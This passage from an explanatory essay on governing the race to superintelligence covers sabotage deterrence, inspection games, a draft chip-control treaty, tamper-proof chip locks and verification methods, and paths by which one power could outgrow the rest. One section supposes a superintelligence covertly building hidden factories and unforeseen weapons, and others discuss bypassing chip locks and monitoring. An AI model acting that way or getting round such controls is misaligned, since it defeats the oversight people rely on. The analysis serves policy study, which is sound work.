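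Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to become a war. Attacks on data centres are no longer unthinkable, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States, although neither host country has nuclear weapons.

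Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that the race itself creates. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack a superintelligence project even without a doctrine, and that an agreed escalation ladder is safer than improvised attacks. This is a convincing case for the ladder but a less convincing one for keeping projects vulnerable, because a state that cannot protect its data centres has more reason to strike first in a crisis.

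### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

A state hit by a nuclear first strike can wait until it is certain it was attacked before it retaliates, because some of its weapons would survive, for example on submarines. Under MAIM, a state that waits may act too late, because, as Mazarr points out, a rival that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block its attack.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
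|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project is becoming dangerous |
| When it must happen | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Chance that it works | Very high | Uncertain |
| What the defector gains by finishing first | No escape from punishment | Possibly complete escape |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ but think critics exaggerate the importance of the difference. They describe MAIM as pre-emption that does not depend on retaliation, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur can even stay anonymous, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring than they suggest, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

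Mazarr believes that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making first strikes part of the system. The Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI, and disperse and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

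The two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see its AI work and disrupt it without missiles. But weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal a powerful model. Strong protection makes a first strike less tempting and false alarms less harmful, but it shields a defector just as well as an honest state. Which is safer depends mainly on how quickly power could shift. Rivals can safely protect their projects if they can stay roughly level throughout, but if one of them could leap ahead within months, protection would remove the others' last chance to stop it.

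### When more than two states can act

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme allows any rival to sabotage a project, so it could in principle cover all twenty states. A later extension of the scheme to several sovereign states draws on older plans for central international control of AI. A secret project is harder to hide when more states are watching, but each state can hope that another will carry out the sabotage.

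States that could each sabotage a rival's AI project face what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma, in which each would prefer that another state act. Suppose that one act of sabotage is enough to stop the project, that the saboteur loses a fifth as much by acting as each state gains if the project is stopped, and that the states cannot coordinate. In the symmetric equilibrium, two states would each act with a probability of 80%, and the project would go unopposed 4% of the time. With nineteen states, each would act with a probability of about 9%, and the project would go unopposed 18% of the time.

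When each state can attack on its own, a false alarm in the most nervous one is enough to cause an attack. If each of nineteen states has a 1% chance a year of mistaking an innocent project for a bid for dominance, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 17% a year. Requiring several states to agree before anyone attacks would make mistaken attacks less likely, but reaching agreement would take time.

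The states most likely to resort to sabotage are probably those with the most to fear and the least AI of their own. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A state without advanced AI also has little to lose from sabotage in return, so a threat to wreck its data centres would do little to deter it.

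Few of the twenty states would have nuclear weapons, and those without them could hardly attack a nuclear-armed defector on their own. They might provide intelligence or money, or impose sanctions, while a nuclear power took the main risk. That power would want protection in return, such as a pledge that all nineteen would treat retaliation against it as an attack on themselves. The pledge would make the nuclear power more willing to act, but could turn a mistaken attack on one data centre into a war involving all twenty.

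## A treaty with inspections and control of AI chips

A state that relies on sabotage has to guess what its rivals are doing in their data centres, so it may attack an innocent rival. Under a treaty with inspections, the twenty states could count one another's AI chips, monitor what the chips were being used for and punish anyone who broke the limits. But inspectors cannot watch every site at once, and states have good reasons to keep them out of some places.

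### Why inspections are random

Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game. In the simplest version, a state chooses whether to comply or cheat, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such a game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A predictable inspector would either waste its visits or invite cheating.

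In the invented example below, the state's payoff is listed first. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always stops a violation in time. A violation that nobody stops lowers the inspector's payoff by 20.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **State cheats** | −10, −1 | 10, −20 |

Write *g* for the state's gain from successful cheating, *f* for its loss if caught, *c* for the cost of an inspection and *D* for the harm from a violation. Each side randomises only if its two options are equally good, which gives

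chance of inspection = *g*/(*g* + *f*) = 10/20 = 50%

chance of cheating = *c*/*D* = 1/20 = 5%.

The penalty does not appear in the second formula, so raising it does not change how often the state cheats. If it rises from 10 to 40, the inspector needs to come only 20% of the time, but the state still cheats 5% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves the rate of cheating.

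The inspector can do better by making a binding promise to inspect 51% of the time. Cheating then loses on average, so the state complies. The inspector must keep visiting a state that it expects to be honest, which is another reason to protect its budget in years when it finds no violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines such promises in a game devised by Melvin Dresher, in which the inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods and the other side counts them. With a binding promise, the other side obeys as long as inspections remain. A treaty with a yearly quota is therefore weakest once the inspectors have used it up.

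Penalties matter more when inspections are unreliable. If an inspection finds only 40% of violations and the penalty is 10, a state under constant inspection still gains 2 on average by cheating. Raising the penalty to 20 makes that an average loss of 2.

### Showing enough without showing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Suppose rivals need to see 60% of a state's AI work to be confident that it is complying, but the state becomes vulnerable if they see more than 40%. Then no level of inspection suits both sides, even if both would prefer a treaty to a race.

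This conflict is severe for AI because an inspector who reads training code to check that a run is legal also learns how the state trains its models, and an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The draft treaty described below would gather chips into declared sites, partly because rivals could watch and disable them more easily there, which would reassure a state that fears a secret project but alarm one that fears an attack.

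Better technology could reduce how much rivals need to see. If they needed to see only 30% in the example, any level between 30% and 40% would work. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

### Finding the chips and checking their work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, and inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 ×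 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that developers have already carried out.

The coalition would first need a register of chips. Within 120 days, each state would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the list every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips and destroy old ones only under supervision. Inspectors would track new chips from factory to data centre. Tracking looks feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. However, China is building its own supply chain.

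Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras and power meters, ask operators to declare each job, and rerun some jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running one.

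The draft relies heavily on people to reveal undeclared work. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and secrecy clauses in employment contracts could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. Inspectors would interview researchers, roughly 5,000 of whom work at the leading AI companies. If a credible report named a site, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

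If each person working on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. AGI could do much of the work of the other 180 people, so whistleblowers may become less useful just as secret projects become more dangerous.

AGI creates a larger problem for the draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Once AGI is widespread, a data centre full of legal AGIs could work on designing a superintelligence without a large training run. To catch this, inspectors would have to know what the AGIs were working on. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring much harder than detecting the training of a new model, and it would expose far more of the users' secrets.

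### Chips that enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could certify to an inspector that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the training method. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the keys used to sign these statements, and it could also destroy the chip.

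The same processor could block forbidden work. It might not start a large training run until several states had approved it, or might not run at all without a current licence. Its software would expire after perhaps three months, so every owner would have to install the latest rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme it considers workable, in which a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to those rules. If the signatories disagree, a majority can extend the old rules, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But a majority might agree to tighter rules and then secretly extend the old, looser ones for its own data centres.

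States would also have to trust that the factory had not tampered with the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If a state had corrupted 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99%. It would be less likely to catch a state that had corrupted only a few devices, but a few might be enough to steal a powerful model.

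Aarne and Petrie test the stability of such an agreement with a model of two powers. Complying is worth 1 and losing a race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If winning is worth *W*, the chance of catastrophe in a race is *d* and the first to defect wins with probability *p*, neither power defects as long as

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If the value of winning, *W*, is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, the agreement holds when *p* is below 0.74. The paper treats these values as reasonable, but the threshold depends heavily on *W*. If *W* is 10 and *d* is unchanged, the agreement holds only if *p* is below 0.11.

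Chips that only report violations would keep *p* near one half, because rivals could respond quickly. But everyone would still own unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement broke down. Chips that block violations would prevent that race, unless one state found a way to bypass the block while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

### What exists and what is still to be built

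*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people. The table compares them with a chip register and with flexible guarantees.

| Method | State of development in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready, or nearly so | Staff may be loyal or good at lying |
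| National intelligence | In use | Other states cannot easily check its findings |
| Register of large chip clusters | Agencies probably know the largest sites, but no shared register exists | Small sites are hard to find |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Not built for this purpose | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that compare power use with declared work | Not built for this purpose | Unsolved technical problems |
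| Security features inside chips | Basic commercial versions exist | A determined state could probably defeat them |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | A design proposal | Rival states must all trust the design and the factory |

If each of the six methods caught half of all violations independently, they would catch 98% in total. The three based on people would catch 88%, which is less than the 92% calculated earlier as necessary to deter a bid for a prize of 10 under mild punishment. Real methods would not be fully independent, since a state that controls a site can work against all of them at once. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips.

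In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. This judgement allowed for developers spreading training across many small sites and for algorithms improving quickly. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where states would resist detailed checks.

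Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors at every declared site, or switching off the chips there, until secure chips exist. They expect secure designs to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to fit to existing chips.

### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. The computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues still used in late 2025. The table shows what this would do to the draft's limits if nobody changed them.

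| Years since the start | Size of an original run that a 10^24 run now matches | H100s needed to match the original 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.6 |

After three years, a legal training run would produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 27 times the cap. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, which at first would need two years for a run of 10^24 operations, could get the same result in 27 days. To keep the original level of safety, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^22 operations and register individual chips.

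The computing needed could fall faster once AGIs do the research. If it fell tenfold each year, the cap would weaken by a factor of a thousand in three years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. If the ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the cap would weaken by a factor of only 2.2 over the same period. But a small team can do such research without much hardware, so this ban is one of the hardest to check. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress.

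The treaty's technical chief could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, even though the visible gap between them had not changed.

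In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, both states have to pay for more intensive monitoring to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating. Matched safety research that each can verify extends this period to 25.5 months, while a one-month delay in responding shortens it to 14.8. Gan's test case, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

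Gan chose these values for illustration, and the detection requirement is low because the assumed prize is small. If a successful advance were worth 10, the requirement would rise to 83%. The states would then need about 32 months to catch a secret advance with a burden they were willing to accept, so the agreement would be too burdensome even at the start. Even where a 32% detection rate is enough for deterrence, a state that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

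The draft treaty would let its council limit the number of new AI chips made each year. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because chips accumulate, so allowing only enough new chips to replace worn-out ones would largely stop it from shrinking.

### What states have accepted before

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that AI inspectors would probably face many of the same difficulties as nuclear inspectors, including secrecy and equipment with both civilian and military uses. It predicts that states will accept only checks that are less costly than nuclear ones until they take AI's dangers more seriously.

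In the 1963 test-ban talks, a disagreement over a few inspections helped keep underground nuclear testing legal. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union feared espionage and would allow no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside.

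The inspection game helps explain the dispute. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and the inspectors chose among them at random. Seven inspections would give a secret test a 10% chance of discovery. That would be enough to deter the test if being caught were nine times as bad for the tester as success was good. With three inspections, being caught would have to be about 22 times as bad. A partial AI treaty could similarly limit the largest data centres and leave small clusters alone, but it would lose its value as small clusters became more capable.

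The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned a whole class of weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Soviet leaders in private, without imposing sanctions, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

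This case casts doubt on the earlier whistleblower calculation. If each of 30,000 employees had a 1% chance a year of informing foreign governments, about 300 would have done so every year. Fear, loyalty and splitting work into separate secret parts can keep the rate far lower.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, relies on promises rather than inspections, as the 1972 convention does. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

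The American chip rule that took effect ten days later is legally binding but is not part of an international agreement. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to access chips they could not import. The rule may slow them, but it does not limit American development, so it gives China no assurance in return. A treaty could offer its members something in exchange. The draft would presume approval for chip sales between members and deny chips to states that stayed out.

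### Restraint by the leading state

Inspections can show what a state is building but not how the state would use it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy.

A government can make its promise more credible by attaching consequences to breaking it, for example by promising publicly so that voters and allies would object. But the commitment problem described earlier remains, because the gains from domination may far outweigh those consequences. Rivals might also believe a president who promises restraint but still fear that power will change that president, or that the next one will have different intentions.

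Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination very difficult or impossible. One example could be chips that require several states' approval for large training runs. Like Delaney, they suggest building respect for foreign sovereignty into the AI, and they propose changing who in government may use powerful systems and how. They concede that restraint is hard to prove if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If rivals are unsure, modest measures could be enough. For example, a government that would attack if it put the risk of subjugation at 20% or more would no longer have reason to do so if reassurance lowered its estimate from 25% to 15%.

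### Which penalties the proposals specify

Under the draft treaty, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, with force as a last resort. Other members promise not to retaliate against a state that takes such actions properly. Each government must also punish researchers within its borders who do forbidden work.

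A state may leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but first it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This condition is meant to stop a state from joining, building up an industry and then withdrawing to race. A state that had decided to race would probably ignore it, as North Korea ignored international pressure after leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

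The council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. When the two agreed, the council could credibly threaten to punish any of the other eighteen states, but it could not credibly threaten the United States or China, the two states most capable of building a superintelligence. If one of them defected, other states would keep the right under the draft to take protective action on credible evidence, and the council would review that action only afterwards. The treaty would provide better evidence of a defection by either country, but would still rely on the threat of sabotage to deter it.

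Gan's model has a milder penalty, in which the other state resumes its own development. This deters a secret advance only if it is discovered early enough for the other state to catch up.

If chips ran on licences that expire, other states could punish a defector without attacking it. They could refuse to renew its licences, and its chips would stop working unless it had found a way to bypass the lock. With three-month licences, the fast-growing defector in the earlier example could double its strength before the last ones ran out. Monthly licences would leave it less time, but they would also give whoever issues them more power to threaten states that had done nothing wrong.

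## Many owners of powerful AI and no common enforcer

Whoever issues chip licences has power over everyone who needs them. An alternative is to have no issuer and let many states, companies and citizens own powerful AI. No owner would have authority over the rest, and each would use its AI to protect itself. This might deter defectors without a common enforcer if defence takes few resources and attacks are easy to notice, because a defector would then have little to gain.

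Such an order would avoid the free-rider problem that weakens most of the others. Under a treaty, each of the twenty states can leave the rest to punish a defector. A state that defends itself benefits directly, so it has a reason to act without a quorum or an enforcement fund. Whether the order can resist a defector then depends on how many resources defence takes.

### When defence is cheaper than attack

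The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), used it to explain why states that want only safety may still arm against each other. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. Two equal states can both be safe if the answer is 50 cents, but if it is two dollars, neither can be, and each has a reason to strike first.

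It also matters whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states arm heavily | States alarm each other but can still be safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but a build-up gives warning | Safest, since states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

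AI mostly belongs in the top row, because a model that helps its owner find and repair flaws in the owner's software can also find flaws in a rival's.

If a defender needs only a tenth of an attacker's resources, each of the twenty states could hold out alone against a rival up to ten times as strong. The fast-growing defector in the earlier example would reach that strength in ten months, about as long as nineteen states had when they worked together at half efficiency. A hundred-to-one advantage would give each state twenty months. A defensive advantage can therefore replace an alliance for a while, but it cannot hold off a rival that keeps growing unless the defender grows too.

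The balance can also change as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found that in both, extra investment by each side helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, for example, the attacker can slip through gaps in the border's defenses when both armies are small, but the defender has enough troops to close those gaps once both are large.

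A simple illustration with invented numbers shows the same pattern in software. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
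|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

AI that makes it easier to search for flaws would help attackers until each side found about half of them, and defenders after that. But this holds only if both sides search equally well. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender 50%, the attacker gets in 99.9% of the time. A secret superintelligence could give its owner a similar advantage.

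Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people can choose to make defence easier by speeding up technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and by being more careful with those that mainly help attackers. One of his examples of easy defence is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and local self-government flourished. In a 2025 follow-up he added a last resort, cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running, which would bring back a common enforcer, at least for emergencies.

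### The attacker's dilemma

An attacker's overall chance of success depends on whether it can try again after failing. Pessimists often assume it can, arguing that an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a defender has to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker can keep trying, it will probably succeed within 69 attempts. But if its first failure exposes and disables it, its chance never rises above 1%.

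Some computer-security specialists call this opposite case the attacker's dilemma. An intruder has to stay hidden through every step of an attack, because the defender needs to notice only one. Larger attacks usually involve more steps. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step, they will notice 40% of attacks with ten steps and 92% with fifty. A 92% detection rate is high enough to deter the earlier bid for a prize of 10 under mild punishment, provided that the defenders also stop every attack they notice. They can make attackers more uncertain by keeping their methods secret.

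Exposing attackers deters them only if they are then penalized. Within a country, police arrest attackers and employers refuse to hire them. In an order without an enforcer, the victim and its friends would have to impose the penalty, so other members could again leave the work to them. Forager bands managed without police partly because a bully's victims lived close enough to attack him in his sleep. Penalties also fail to deter some attackers, who act from spite or misjudge their chances, so defenders have to stop them physically.

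### Weapons that nobody has seen

All this assumes that defenders know what an attack looks like, can survive it and can reach the attacker afterwards. A superintelligence could invent a weapon nobody was watching for, and would need no human accomplices who might reveal its plans. Before doing anything hostile, it could build factories underground or in space, where rivals might never find them.

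Hidden factories would also weaken retaliation. If a defector doubles its capacity every three months, destroying half of that capacity sets it back only three months, and destroying 90% sets it back ten. A defector that cares only about winning might accept either loss.

How much this changes depends on how quickly AI can be improved. If training each improved model takes three to six months, a project with a six-month lead gets only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals reach its starting point. The project also needs time to turn intelligence into weapons, while rivals with slightly weaker AI can work openly on defences. If the system can improve itself within days, these delays may not protect anyone.

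Dispersed power looks much safer if everyone has AGI and nobody builds anything stronger. But keeping things that way would require the monitoring and punishment that dispersing power was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

A power can also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Suppose two equal powers grow at 100% and 50% a year. The faster one produces 81% of their combined output after five years and 95% after ten. It has broken no rule, so the other has nothing to punish. If one of the twenty states grew at 100% a year and the other nineteen at 50%, it would produce half the total output after about ten years.

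Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares of world output. After AGI, however, a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger, although Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. In the simplest version, without trade or copying, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has

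*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and grows at 10% a year, while the smaller one grows at 5%. The larger country's share rises from 67% to 75% after five years, 92% after nine and 99% shortly before the tenth. In year ten the formula gives it infinite output, so the model cannot hold that long.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United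 States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be painful, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a bloc whose economy was about to double every year might accept a brief loss.

Copying by rivals is a bigger obstacle for the leader. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, one year behind. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice the rival's output, or 67% of their combined total. If output doubles every month, the leader has 4,096 times the rival's output. Rivals that can copy may therefore keep a substantial share of output while growth is moderate but lose it when growth becomes very fast.

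Davidson expects a great deal of copying because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by helping foreign firms build new machines. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to prevent this copying. In his view, the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make the effort.

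In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argues that copying would not continue once AIs do all the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and human spies would have no research jobs to take. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

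There is already some evidence that AI speeds up its own development. The independent evaluator METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

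The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show that the company is pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's lead or lag stays the same if its rivals speed up equally, but if they continue at the old pace, it gains a year's worth of their progress on them every year. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

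A bloc that outgrew the others might not stay united. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other forty-nine, and then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Fear of ending up among those twenty-five might stop the fifty-one from forming a bloc in the first place. But he thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

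Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead after its rivals matched its technology. Even a modest lead might be enough if the first country to arrive could keep everything. If countries claimed space only in proportion to their output, existing inequality would persist but not grow.

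Davidson considers it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it overtakes the rest within nine months. If it doubles only once a year, overtaking the rest takes almost nine years even if their capital does not grow, which gives governments time to intervene.

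### Whether good values can compete

Even if nobody attacks and no single power outgrows the rest, competition could gradually favour owners who care about little besides growth. Joe Carlsmith examined this danger in "Can Goodness Compete?", his keynote at the 2025 workshop on life after AGI.

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off. The examples in Schaeffer's notes of the talk are arms races and a rush into space in which everyone uses up resources to arrive first. All the competitors would prefer to stop, so an agreement that each could trust the others to keep could solve the problem. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make them easier.

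Agreements do not help against actors who value growth itself, whom Carlsmith calls "locusts", because a society with other goals has nothing to offer them in return for slowing down. A society that wants to build cities or reduce suffering can usually copy a ruthless rival's methods and then use what it gains for its own goals, an idea the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption fails if the fastest way to grow is to burn everything within reach, because a society that copied this method would destroy what it wanted to use.

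Even a small difference in priorities could matter over a long time. Suppose a locust reinvests all its income and grows at 10% a year, while a society that starts at the same size spends a fifth of its income on its citizens and grows at 8%. The society has 14% of their combined wealth after a century and 2.5% after two. By then the locust is 39 times as rich, though the society might survive if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Carlsmith has heard people say confidently that defence will have the advantage in space warfare, but he is less sure.

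Good values could also be a handicap in more familiar ways. People who refuse to lie or steal give up some ways of winning, and people who care about human beings have to protect their fragile bodies. Actors that don't check whether they are doing harm may move faster than those that do.

Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might have some value. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and if any sufficiently capable mind is conscious, their world would contain conscious beings. But he finds it plausible enough that unlimited competition would be terrible, and so thinks people should not simply allow it. Preventing locusts from arising or growing would require some control over what everyone may create. He finds this frightening too, because whoever had that control could use it to crush dissent or stop all change.

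### How competition shapes states

States may face a milder version of this pressure even if no government values growth for its own sake. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that a state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so rivalry between states favors institutions that help states compete. In a passage quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

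They support this with the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantry armies. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

A new technology can lower welfare even in states that avoid its worst uses. Suppose states can choose among three forms, with these invented scores, and survive only if their strength is within three points of the strongest available form.

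| Form of state | Citizens' welfare | Competitive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 8 | 6 |
| Strict | 5 | 8 |
| Automated police state | 2 | 10 |

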